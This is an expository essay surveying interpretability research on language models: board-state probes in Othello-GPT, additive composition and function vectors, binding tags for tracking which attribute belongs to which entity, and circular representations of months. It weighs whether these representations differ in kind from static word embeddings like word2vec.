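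They then added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a single square to the hidden states and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. This reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had already shown, with a more complicated intervention, that such changes work even for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. If the model had learned only associations between recent moves and likely next moves, we would not expect its predictions to match the altered boards.

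The network may still compute the board with many separate rules rather than by following the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even when Othello-GPT has only one layer, too few to replay dozens of moves one after another. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Yet changing the model's representation of the board in late positions changed the predicted moves to match, with an average of 0.112 errors. The model apparently uses the board alongside some simpler method.

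If a model worked out the board using local rules, that would be evidence against a unified simulation of the game. Its representation would still contain new information, because the rules produce disc colours that an unordered list of moves doesn't contain. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board, so the result isn't peculiar to one network.

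### One board, two histories

Two Othello games can reach the same board through different moves. If a model's knowledge of the game is organised around boards, it should treat the two games alike when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained models a little further on a small set of labelled games, and checked how the models labelled other games.

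One study measured how consistently a model gave the same label to Othello games with the same board (1 is a perfect score). A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and an untrained one scored 0.708. On a second measure, which rewards different labels for different boards, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the untrained one 0.843. Four other types of network improved on the first measure after training on Othello, but all of them got worse on the second.

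Vafa and colleagues found that the trained models tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained models to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed boards often had discs in the wrong colour but exactly the right legal moves. The original task was to predict moves, and separating such boards would have helped little with that.

This result is consistent with the linear probe's 99.6 per cent accuracy. In a GPT-type model, different texts almost never produce exactly the same hidden state, so two move sequences that reach the same board almost always produce different vectors. Further training can use differences between these vectors that a probe learns to ignore. A representation of the board can therefore be present, and even affect the predicted moves, without the model relying on it to learn a new task.

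In other domains, too, a model can predict well without having a coherent world model. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict gravitational force and fitted a formula to its answers for each of five samples of solar systems. The five formulas were all different, and none resembled Newton's law. Drożdż and Heilbron cite similar work on city navigation, in which transformers predicted routes almost perfectly but had spatially incoherent maps.

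Chess offers another exact test. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides ten million games for comparing how well different types of network track the board. It trains the networks on the correct positions, so a high score would show that a network can track state, but not that it would learn to do so from predicting moves alone.

### Where the information is new

None of the main probing studies ran its probes on static embeddings. This matters little for averaged vectors, which discard order and so must fail on some stories and some games. Othello-GPT provides the best evidence for the stronger claim that training produced the missing information. A linear probe can read disc colours from its hidden states, information that a bag of moves lacks. An untrained network has much less of this information, and changing the colours encoded in the hidden states changes the output. But Othello-GPT is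 a small network trained on a single game.

For ordinary text, CodeLlama-13B's hidden states meet the criterion when a question asks about one box. The 2021 beaker experiments don't meet it, and Llama 7B's answers give no evidence that the model does. The probes on CodeLlama-13B detected no continuously updated record of the whole situation, which would be a more impressive achievement. The largest model in that study, Llama-3.1-70B, dates from 2024, so models that are much stronger could work differently.

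The conclusion for text also depends on the readout. Static embeddings can match language models on many of the tidying stories if the readout can search the embeddings in order for the last sentence about an object. Stories about swapped boxes would be a better test, because a linear readout of static embeddings fails on them even when it has access to word order.

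## Do models combine meanings in ways that adding vectors cannot?

Linear readouts fail on stories about swapped boxes because they can only add. Adding is also the usual way to combine static embeddings. Language models add vectors in every layer too, so it isn't obvious that they combine meanings in any other way.

### Analogies and phrases by addition

Word2vec became famous for completing analogies. If you subtract the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and add the vector for *woman*, the nearest word is *queen*. The method also works for some word endings. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example in which adding the difference between *walker* and *walk* to *swim* gives *swimmer*, although "-er" never appears as a word in the training text.

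Analogy tests usually exclude the three input words as answers, which makes the tests easier than they look. If *queen* is the closest neighbour of *woman* among the remaining words, even adding an offset of zero to *woman* would give the right answer. Analogy scores therefore partly measure how close related words are to each other.

To represent a phrase, people usually add or average the vectors of its words. But addition gives the same result in any order:

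$$\vec{\text{dog}}+\vec{\text{bites}}+\vec{\text{man}}=\vec{\text{man}}+\vec{\text{bites}}+\vec{\text{dog}}$$

Adding word vectors gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector, so no readout can tell them apart. Multiplying the word vectors entry by entry has the same flaw.

Weighting each word's vector by its position before adding preserves word order without extra dimensions, although the words still overlap in the same space. A more expressive scheme represents some words as matrices. An adjective's matrix turns a noun's vector into a phrase's vector. If vectors have 300 dimensions, each adjective needs 90,000 numbers, and a verb that combines a subject and an object this way would need 27 million.

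Tensor products are cheaper. Each role in the sentence, such as biter or bitten, gets a short vector *r*. The scheme multiplies every entry of a word's vector *f* by every entry of its role's vector, then adds up the resulting tables:

$$h=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i$$

With 300-dimensional words and three roles, *h* needs only 900 numbers, though each extra level of nesting (a sentence inside a sentence) triples that. A linear step can recover the word in any role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the hypothesis that neural networks' representations have this form.

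Using tensor products would differ less from using static embeddings than it might seem. With the role vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the tensor product is the three word vectors side by side. A readout that reads static embeddings in order gets the same input. The difficult part is working out that the dog is still the biter in "the man was bitten by the dog", and the formula doesn't do this because it takes the roles as given.

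### Phrase vectors that are nearly sums

Some phrase vectors from modern models are close to simple sums of their parts' vectors. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the vectors of compounds such as *bookstore* and *dumbbell* from the vectors of their parts. They used embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which turn a text into a single vector. Plain addition gave an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the true vector, while entry-by-entry multiplication failed completely. The best method, a regression with a separate linear map for each part, reached 0.87, and a small neural network did no better.

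Invented compounds such as *zoodough* were about as predictable as real ones. This is unsurprising, since a model trained without *zoodough* can only build its representation from the word's pieces. A similarity of 0.87 also leaves about a quarter of the vector's squared length unexplained, and that part could be noise or the meaning that *dumbbell* has beyond *dumb* and *bell*.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whole sentences in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They labelled requests with the concepts mentioned, such as a film's genre and a cinema's name, then predicted the average vector for each new combination of labels by adding up a vector for each label. They compared the layers of one sentence model and found that this additive structure grew stronger with depth, then weakened at the top layer. Guo and colleagues point out that addition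 cannot capture idioms like *hot dog* or sarcasm like "Great job, you broke it again". Their labels also record which concepts a sentence mentions but not who does what to whom, so the test cannot detect a difference like the one between the two dog sentences.

### Different vectors or only bigger models?

In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) asked whether embeddings from large language models differ significantly from classical ones or only benefit from scale, which is almost exactly the question of degree or kind. They compared seven models with over a billion parameters and six smaller "classical" ones. Only two of the classical models, word2vec and GloVe, are static embeddings. Others, such as SBERT, are themselves transformers.

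They gave each model single words without context, took the final hidden state (averaged across pieces if the word had several), and tested analogies. The table shows the share of correct answers for addition and for LRCos, a method that first learns from examples what kind of word the answer should be.

| Model | Type | Addition | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-002 | Embedding model | 0.41 | 0.38 |
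| PaLM 2 (Gecko) | Embedding model | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| GloVe | Static embedding | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| word2vec | Static embedding | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Text generator | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Text generator | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Size doesn't explain these scores, because LLaMA3 does far worse than GloVe. A more obvious difference is that ADA-002 and Gecko are built to produce useful vectors, while LLaMA3's final layer prepares a prediction of the next word. Its final state at *Athens* may therefore encode more about what could follow the word than about the city. A single word is also unusual input for a text generator, and it can be ambiguous. Even the ranking at the top depends on the method, since GloVe beats ADA-002 under LRCos.

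Despite LLaMA's low scores, its vectors do contain word2vec's structure, mixed with information about spelling and other things. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) shows this using hidden states from earlier layers of Llama-2-7B, for words placed after a short phrase such as "She travelled to". On the raw states, analogies by addition worked 47 per cent of the time. Passing the states through the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings raised accuracy to 80 per cent, and it stayed high when only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions were kept. These scores aren't comparable with those of Mahajan and colleagues, because the right answer had far fewer competitors in this test.

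Mahajan and colleagues also tested 1,200 words in context, using sentences that another language model wrote to include them. They measured the angle between a word's vectors in different versions of a sentence. When they jumbled the word order, the angle averaged 57 degrees in LLaMA2 and about 17 degrees in the two smaller transformers. LLaMA2's vectors are therefore very sensitive to word order, whereas a sum of vectors is the same in any order.

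Whether they are sensitive to meaning is less clear. In every model, a paraphrase turned the word's vector further than replacing a nearby word with its opposite did (41 degrees against 22 in LLaMA2), probably because a paraphrase changes more words. This half of the study also leaves out static embeddings, whose angle would always be zero. It shows that context changes the vectors, which was already known, but does not answer the original question.

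### Relations that models complete by adding a vector

Language models sometimes get from one word to a related one by adding a vector, as word2vec does. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced how GPT-2 Medium answered a question about the capital of Poland. They applied the model's output step to the hidden state at each layer to see which word ranked highest. The top word was *Poland* up to layer 18 and changed to *Warsaw* at layer 19, because the small neural network in that layer added a vector to the hidden state.

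They then used the same vector while the model continued a meaningless pattern, "table mug free China", which gives no hint about capitals. *Beijing* became the model's top prediction. Across many countries, the right capital moved from about tenth place to third on average and came first 21 per cent of the time. A similar vector for capitalising words put the right answer first 54 per cent of the time, and one for the past tense did so 8 per cent of the time. In a larger model, GPT-J, the effect was strong only for capitalisation.

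The vector-addition mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, which are also the relations that suit static embeddings. This is good evidence of continuity with word2vec, but the model still has to choose the right vector to add for each question, and it doesn't make that choice by addition.

### Function vectors

The vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) seem to represent whole tasks. To find one, the researchers gave a model prompts containing ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and recorded each attention head's average output. They then ran prompts with the answers shuffled, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, the *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads that raised this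 probability most.

Adding this vector to a hidden state makes the model perform the task without any examples. On six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer when given examples, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent for GPT-J and from 8 to 84 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reproduced the result in Qwen3 models but could not yet reproduce it in Gemma3.

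A function vector looks like another word2vec offset, but antonyms show that it can't be one. Suppose a fixed offset *a* turned every word into its opposite:

$$\vec{\text{big}}+a=\vec{\text{small}},\qquad \vec{\text{small}}+a=\vec{\text{big}}$$

If adding the same offset *a* turned *big* into *small* and *small* into *big*, then 2*a* = 0, so *a* would be zero and *big* would equal *small*. Yet adding GPT-J's antonym vector produces the right opposite 48 per cent of the time. The vector has almost no effect when added in the last layers, which suggests that it only specifies the task and that the layers after it compute the opposite.

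This proof rules out only a fixed offset. A matrix could swap *big* and *small* by reflecting each onto the other, so a slightly more expressive readout might recover antonyms from static embeddings.

Function vectors can also combine by addition. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as when it was given ten examples. The same method almost never worked for antonyms or French translations.

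### Vector programs

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, François Chollet (2023) argues that language models extend what word2vec began. Both place tokens in a space where words that occur together are close, and learn useful operations as a by-product. Word2vec learned simple ones, such as a vector that makes nouns plural. In Chollet's picture, a language model stores millions of "vector programs", such as one that rewrites a poem in the style of Shakespeare, and a prompt retrieves one of them. Function vectors, reported the same month, fit this picture quite well.

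Chollet describes a continuity in how word2vec and language models learn and organise their space, but the programs that language models learn are "highly non-linear functions". More text or more dimensions would not turn a fixed offset into such a function. Chollet compares word2vec to logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and language models to modern computer vision. A linear classifier can never solve the matching-cards task from the colours alone, however much data it has, so the analogy supports a difference in kind in what the models can do.

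Experiments have since found tasks that a single added vector cannot handle. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a *task vector*, a close relative of a function vector, acts like a single blended example. It also argues that a simplified transformer can learn only a rank-one mapping from one example, which sends every input to some multiple of the same vector. If such a mapping sends *x* to *y* and *y* back to *x*, then *x* and *y* are both multiples of that vector, and *y* can only be *x* or −*x*.

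Dong and colleagues therefore predicted failure on two-way tasks, such as turning capitals into small letters and vice versa. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-7B got every letter right. With a task vector, it scored 91 and 99 per cent on the two directions separately but 55 per cent on the mixture, where it found the right letter but confused upper and lower case. Antonyms were an exception, at 73 per cent, as the theory predicts if opposites are roughly *x* and −*x*. Adding one vector thus doesn't always reproduce what the model does with a full set of examples. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) also predicts that vector algebra will be hard to find in more general language tasks, because their tokens interact in complex ways.

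### One step or two

Models can also chain operations. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. When the model went from *bogus* to *auténtico*, the hidden states in the middle layers pointed clearly to *authentic*. But when it went from a film to the director's year of birth, the hidden states contained no detectable trace of the director.

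The model tended to skip the middle step on tasks where a fixed offset led from the input's token embedding to the answer's output vector (r² = 0.65). On this account, a model uses addition for the combinations it has effectively memorised and works out the rest in steps. But the measure of fit may be misleading. Years probably have similar vectors, so an offset can point towards years in general without picking out the right one.

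Models are also unreliable at chaining two steps. On questions where Llama 3 could do each step separately, the smallest version failed to combine them 72 per cent of the time and the largest 39 per cent. o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, failed 18 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason this way. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) suggests that this may be because standard attention relates only two tokens at a time, while many such tasks depend on three or more. Several layers can build larger combinations out of pairs, but a model has a limited number of layers.

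### An operation or a property of the vectors

Most of this evidence concerns what models do to vectors, whereas the working definitions concern what a readout can extract from them, and these can differ. Adding GPT-J's antonym vector to word2vec's *big* would be useless, because the procedure the vector triggers is in GPT-J's later layers. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to references in a programming language, which don't contain a function's code but let a program call it. Conversely, a readout that multiplies solves the matching-cards task without any change to word2vec's vectors.

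A non-additive operation therefore counts towards a difference in kind between representations only if its result appears in the hidden states, where a simple probe can read it. The *authentic* in Llama 3's middle layers comes close to meeting this condition, since the prompt is a question about *bogus* and doesn't contain its opposite. But the opposite of *bogus* is a lasting fact about one word, so a fixed vector could store it.

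A better test would use meanings that depend on two words together, as in "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad". Sorting these phrases into praise and criticism has the same form as the matching cards example, so a linear probe on static embeddings must get at least one phrase wrong.

Word2vec could pass the test by storing "not bad" as a single phrase, so the test would need rarer combinations like "not tedious". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tries to build a function vector for understanding negated sentences and apply it to new ones, which again tests an operation. To test the vectors, one would train a linear probe on the hidden states at the end of some of these negated phrases and see whether it correctly classifies phrases with adjectives that weren't in its training data.

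## How do models keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing?

"Not tedious" combines two words that describe one thing. When a text describes several things, a model also has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing, which is called *binding*. "A red square and a blue circle" contains the same words as "a blue square and a red circle", so adding up the words' fixed vectors gives the same total. How people bind attributes is an old problem in psychology. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) point out in *Slot Machines* that people see two separate shapes, not "a soup of reddish blue circular squareness".

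A language model has to match attributes to things anew in each text, because it can't learn from training what colour a square will be in a text it hasn't read yet.

### Matching tags

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city Bob lives in. Their main model, LLaMA-30B, learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it can get the link between Bob and Thailand only from the text.

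They propose that the model marks each pair with a tag called a *binding ID*. Each pair gets a different tag, whatever the words are. The hidden states at *Alice* then encode both Alice and the first pair's tag, and those at *France* encode both France and the same tag. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks up the country whose tag matches hers.

Feng and Steinhardt also propose that the model attaches a tag by simple addition:

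$$h(\text{Alice})=f_E(\text{Alice})+b_E(1),\qquad h(\text{France})=f_A(\text{France})+b_A(1)$$

Here *f* is the part that depends on the word, and *b*(1) is the tag for the first pair. Each tag has one version for people and another for countries, and the model treats the two as a match.

A toy example with four numbers per word shows how this would work. The first two identify the word and the last two are the tag. For simplicity, people and countries use the same tags.

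| Word | Original state | After swapping the countries' tags |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | (5, 2, 1, 0) | (5, 2, 1, 0) |
| France | (3, 1, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0, 1) |
| Bob | (4, 6, 0, 1) | (4, 6, 0, 1) |
| Thailand | (1, 3, 0, 1) | (1, 3, 1, 0) |

The second tag minus the first is (0, 0, −1, 1). Adding this to *France* and subtracting it from *Thailand* swaps their tags and leaves the rest of each vector unchanged. Alice's tag now has a dot product of 1 with Thailand's and 0 with France's, so the model should output that Alice lives in Bangkok.

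In the real model, Feng and Steinhardt could not isolate individual tags, but they only needed the difference between two of them. They averaged the hidden states at the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average at the first country, which cancelled out the effects of the particular countries. They then used this difference to swap the tags and measured how often the model still gave the answer that was correct for the original text, after correcting for its bias towards countries mentioned later.

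| Change to the hidden states | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Same changes with random vectors | 97–98% | 100% |

The double swap is the most convincing result, because the second change undid the effect of the first. If the changes had only damaged the hidden states, making two should have been at least as harmful as making one.

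The tags also work outside the sentences they came from. In texts with three people, the model was right 88 per cent of the time with tags taken from the same kind of sentence, 71 per cent with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, and 30 per cent with no tags, which is about chance. With tags from sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", it was right 87 per cent of the time. The names and countries in those sentences are not next to each other, so a tag can't just mean that two words are adjacent.

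Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model stored each answer's letter together with its text instead of using separate tags.

They also tried mixtures of tags, including some well outside the original range. Most of these worked, as long as the two tags were far enough apart. When the tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance for two people. This didn't matter much in their experiments, which had only two or three pairs per text, but it could matter a lot in longer lists.

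### Three routes to the answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tests lists of up to 20 groups of words. It distinguishes three ways to answer "What does Tim love?" after "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea."

The *positional* route locates Tim in the fourth group and returns that group's item. Most researchers had assumed models worked this way. The *lexical* route searches for the group that contains the word *Tim*. The *reflexive* route follows a pointer to the answer word itself.

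A GPT-type model sometimes needs the reflexive route because it reads from left to right. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer, *Tim*, comes before *tea* in the list, so the hidden state at *Tim* can't record that Tim's item is tea. But the state at *tea* can store a pointer back to *Tim*, which the model retrieves when *tea* appears again in the question.

All three routes normally give the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They copied the hidden state at the end of this question into the model's run on the first text, just before it retrieved its answer. The model should answer *jam* if the copied state means "the second group", *ale* if it means "the group with Ann", and *pie* if it is a pointer to *pie*.

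A copied state might also produce *pie* because it already contains the answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, which the first text never mentions. The model did not answer *cod* when they copied the state at the same layer, but it did when they copied the state one layer later. The state at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer to the answer, which failed because *cod* was not in the first text.

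The main experiment covered nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It used two tasks for all the models and ten for two of the smaller ones. In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. There, the models relied more on the reflexive route if the answer was the first item in its group, and more on the lexical route if it was the last.

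Position fails for groups in the middle of the list because the model can't tell neighbouring groups apart. Many of its answers came from groups close to the one the copied position indicated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used a linear probe to read a group's number from the hidden states. They could easily identify the first and last groups, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. We would expect this from Feng and Steinhardt's result for tags that are close together.

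Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three routes in a formula for the score of the item in group *i*:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid p,\sigma_p^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf 1[i=l]+w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf 1[i=r]$$

The positional route contributes a bell curve centred on group *p*, whose width depends on where *p* is in the list. The lexical and reflexive routes add weight only to the groups they point to, *l* and *r*. The weights *w* come from fitting the formula to part of the data, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary with place in the list.

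For Gemma-2-2B, the predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale where 1 means identical. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all 20 groups as equally likely, because the position-only version puts all its probability on one group and is often wrong. Keeping all three routes but replacing the bell curve with a single spike gave 0.85, so the blur is an important part of the model's behaviour. The 0.95 measures similarity under artificial conflicts between routes, not accuracy on ordinary questions. When two routes pointed to the same item, the model consistently chose it.

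Other researchers have since found similar routes. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates an order-based route from a lexical one in the vectors that attention compares, and finds that the lexical route uses more dimensions. This makes sense, since the lexical route has to distinguish words and not just positions in a list.

### A grid of people and relations

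Most real texts give more than one fact about each person. In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin", a tag for "second person" would not distinguish Austin from Berlin. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) therefore gives each city two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, in the order the text introduces them, so Berlin's numbers are (2, 2).

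They recorded the hidden states at such words in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B and used partial least squares, a type of linear regression, to find the few directions that best predicted both numbers. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When they plotted the words along the two strongest directions, the points formed a rough grid, with a cell for each combination of person and relation. They found the same structure in Qwen3-8B.

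To test whether the model uses this grid, they asked it to complete "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which requires inferring the relation from Sean's example. They then moved the hidden state at *Berlin* to different points on the grid. The model gave *Berlin* the highest score when the word's state was in its own cell, and the score fell smoothly as they moved the state away. Shifting the question's hidden states towards the next person or relation raised the score of the corresponding answer. Larger disturbances along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbances along random directions had little effect.

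Dai and colleagues agree with Feng and Steinhardt that the tags follow the order in which things are introduced and lie in a small linear subspace. But Feng and Steinhardt's tags are supposed to be independent of the words they mark, and Dai and colleagues' cells are not entirely independent of them. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", have similar positions on the grid.

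The cells also transfer less well. A projection fitted to texts on one topic varied in how well it worked on other topics. Adding a correction to the hidden states improved the fit, but Dai and colleagues calculated a separate correction for each cell. Choosing the right correction requires already knowing the cell that the projection is supposed to identify, so some of the improvement may come from the correction itself.

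The grid is compatible with the three routes that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. It is essentially a positional route with a second dimension, and the smooth fall in the score resembles their bell curve. The two papers differ mainly in what they tested. Dai and colleagues did not try to separate the grid from lexical or reflexive retrieval, and the text patterns they describe have only three entities, so just one is in the middle.

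### How binding develops during training

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 17-line programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q". The last line names one variable, and the model has to find its value by following a chain of up to four steps while ignoring other chains.

For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer was a digit and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the model learned to give the number on the first or second line, where long chains often start. Much later, accuracy rose above 99 per cent as the model began to follow the chains. By then, 10 directions in the hidden states encoded the numbers and 26 encoded the variable names. Swapping only the parts of the hidden states along these directions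 between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92 per cent of the time for numbers and 87 per cent for names.

After training, the model still used its first-line shortcut when the answer was in the first line. So a model that can bind variables might not do so on an easy question.

The training data also affects which route a model learns. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on written lists of up to eight coloured shapes. The model relied almost entirely on position, and its accuracy on longer lists was only 37.2 per cent. They then trained it further with pictures of the shapes, which have no fixed reading order. The model switched to matching by content, and its accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5 per cent, though it had never trained on more than eight shapes.

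Ordinary language models seem to need both enough training and a certain size to learn binding. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models lists of six random name–task pairs and asked for one person's task. They used a linear probe to predict the task from a middle layer's hidden state at the end of the question. In models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probe's accuracy stayed near the 17 per cent expected from guessing among the six tasks. In models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, it rose during training to between 65 and 71 per cent.

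*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar delay in OLMo-2. From the earliest checkpoint, both model sizes tested could copy a repeated label, but only the 7-billion-parameter model learned to retrieve labels that had appeared just once.

### Do the tags make hidden states different in kind?

A fixed vector for *red* can't record that red belongs to the square in one text and the circle in the next. Tags can, because the model assigns them while reading, and they work for pairs that it has never seen together. Dai and colleagues tested their grid on texts in which, for example, the nurse is male and the CEO is female. Their projection matched genders to the right people 94 per cent of the time in texts that contradicted stereotypes and 95 per cent in texts that agreed with them. Word associations would do much worse on the first group. (In the example they print, the people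 and the genders come in the same order, so position may have helped.)

On the other hand, the tags look a lot like word2vec vectors. The model adds them to other vectors, and changing a binding by adding the difference between two tags is much like turning *king* into *queen*. Some of this resemblance may come from the methods, which estimate tags by averaging and so assume that they are additive. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which uses similar methods, acknowledges that these methods could underestimate non-linear binding.

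We can check what additive tags would contribute under the working definitions. Suppose that a linear probe reads the fixed vectors of two colours and two shapes in order, and has to say whether the square is red:

| Text | Is the square red? |
|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | Yes |
| blue circle, red square | Yes |
| blue square, red circle | No |
| red circle, blue square | No |

This has the same form as the matching cards. Together, the two "yes" texts have the same words in each position as the two "no" texts, so a linear probe must misclassify at least one of the four.

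If each hidden state were exactly a word's vector plus a tag for the first or second pair, the tags would add the same amount to all four scores, and the probe would fail for the same reason. Adding tags therefore doesn't by itself make hidden states different in kind for this readout, even though the model assigns the tags while reading.

Comparing tags solves the problem. Attention can compare them by taking dot products, then copy the matching item to the end of the question, where a linear probe can read it. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe reached 65 to 71 per cent there. The average of the fixed vectors would show which six tasks were in the list, but not which one belonged to the person in the question. No probe on that average could do better than one in six, whatever corpus the vectors came from. This is a difference in kind for this readout, and it doesn't come from the architecture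 alone, because it grew during training.

The model can also act on this information when researchers shift its hidden states towards the probe's answer. At the end of training, this raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on the questions from 32 to 75 per cent. The improvement doesn't show that the model normally uses the same direction. Bogdan and Lindsey found a case where a model seems not to use information that a probe can read. In Qwen3-32B, the hidden states at Bob's description also contain the trait of Alice, the character before him, but changing that copy of her trait had virtually no effect on whether the model said that anyone was tall.

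The difference would again disappear if the readout could compare vectors itself, because it could find the person's name in the list of fixed vectors and return the task next to it.

### What failures could reveal

Models lose track of bindings as lists get longer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs it took for recall to fall halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. Across 29 models, this number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test allowed. The same weakness appears in practical tasks. In *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026), GPT-5-Nano had to turn descriptions of transport problems into equations. It got every small problem right but only 32 per cent of the large ones, which need the same kind of equations but with many more numbers to put in the right places.

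These failures don't count against a difference in kind, since averaged fixed vectors already fail with two pairs. The pattern of errors is more informative. If a model represents position as a blurred quantity, its wrong answers should come from neighbouring items, just as a child who can only estimate confuses 10 with 11 but not with 20. If it matches by content, its errors should not depend on distance in the list. The results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that models combine a blurred representation of position with two more precise mechanisms that compensate for it.

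Sentences that require two bindings at one word are a harder test. Bogdan and Lindsey used "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." At *food*, a model has to record who prepares it and who consumes it. Adding up the vectors for the two names and two verbs would lose who does which. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger open models were often wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

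Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded even with the combined sentences. If they store both facts in the hidden state at *food*, a linear probe there should identify who prepares the food, even for names the probe wasn't trained on. That would be good evidence of a representation that goes beyond adding a tag to a word. But Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these models might instead spread the two facts over neighbouring tokens, so each token would still need only one binding.

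## Are circles, curves and maps in representation space new?

The grid of people and relations that Dai and colleagues found is one of many regular shapes in hidden states. The months of the year and the days of the week each form a circle. Years lie along a curve that bends back and forth through several dimensions, and researchers call these bends ripples. American states form something like a map.

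These shapes looked like discoveries about large models, partly because many researchers had assumed that a model represents a concept as a single direction, which a hidden state has more or less of. A circle needs two directions, and neither means much alone. The circle also looked useful, since a model could find the month five months after November by turning five-twelfths of the way round. Nobody had trained the models to arrange months this way, yet the same shapes appeared in different models. As David and Fomin note in *Context Is King* (2026), it is natural to read such a shape as part of a stored model of the world that the network learns in training and looks up when needed.

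### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues derive the circle from the table of co-occurrence statistics that word2vec compresses, but replace PMI with a close relative:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here *P*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of *i* and *j*, and *P*<sub>i</sub>*P*<sub>j</sub> is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. For *river* and *bank*, whose PMI was 3.0 in the earlier example, *M* is 1.8. The two measures are closer for a pair that occurs at half the chance rate, where PMI is −0.69 and *M* is −0.67. *M* always stays between −2 and 2, which keeps extreme pairs from dominating the fit.

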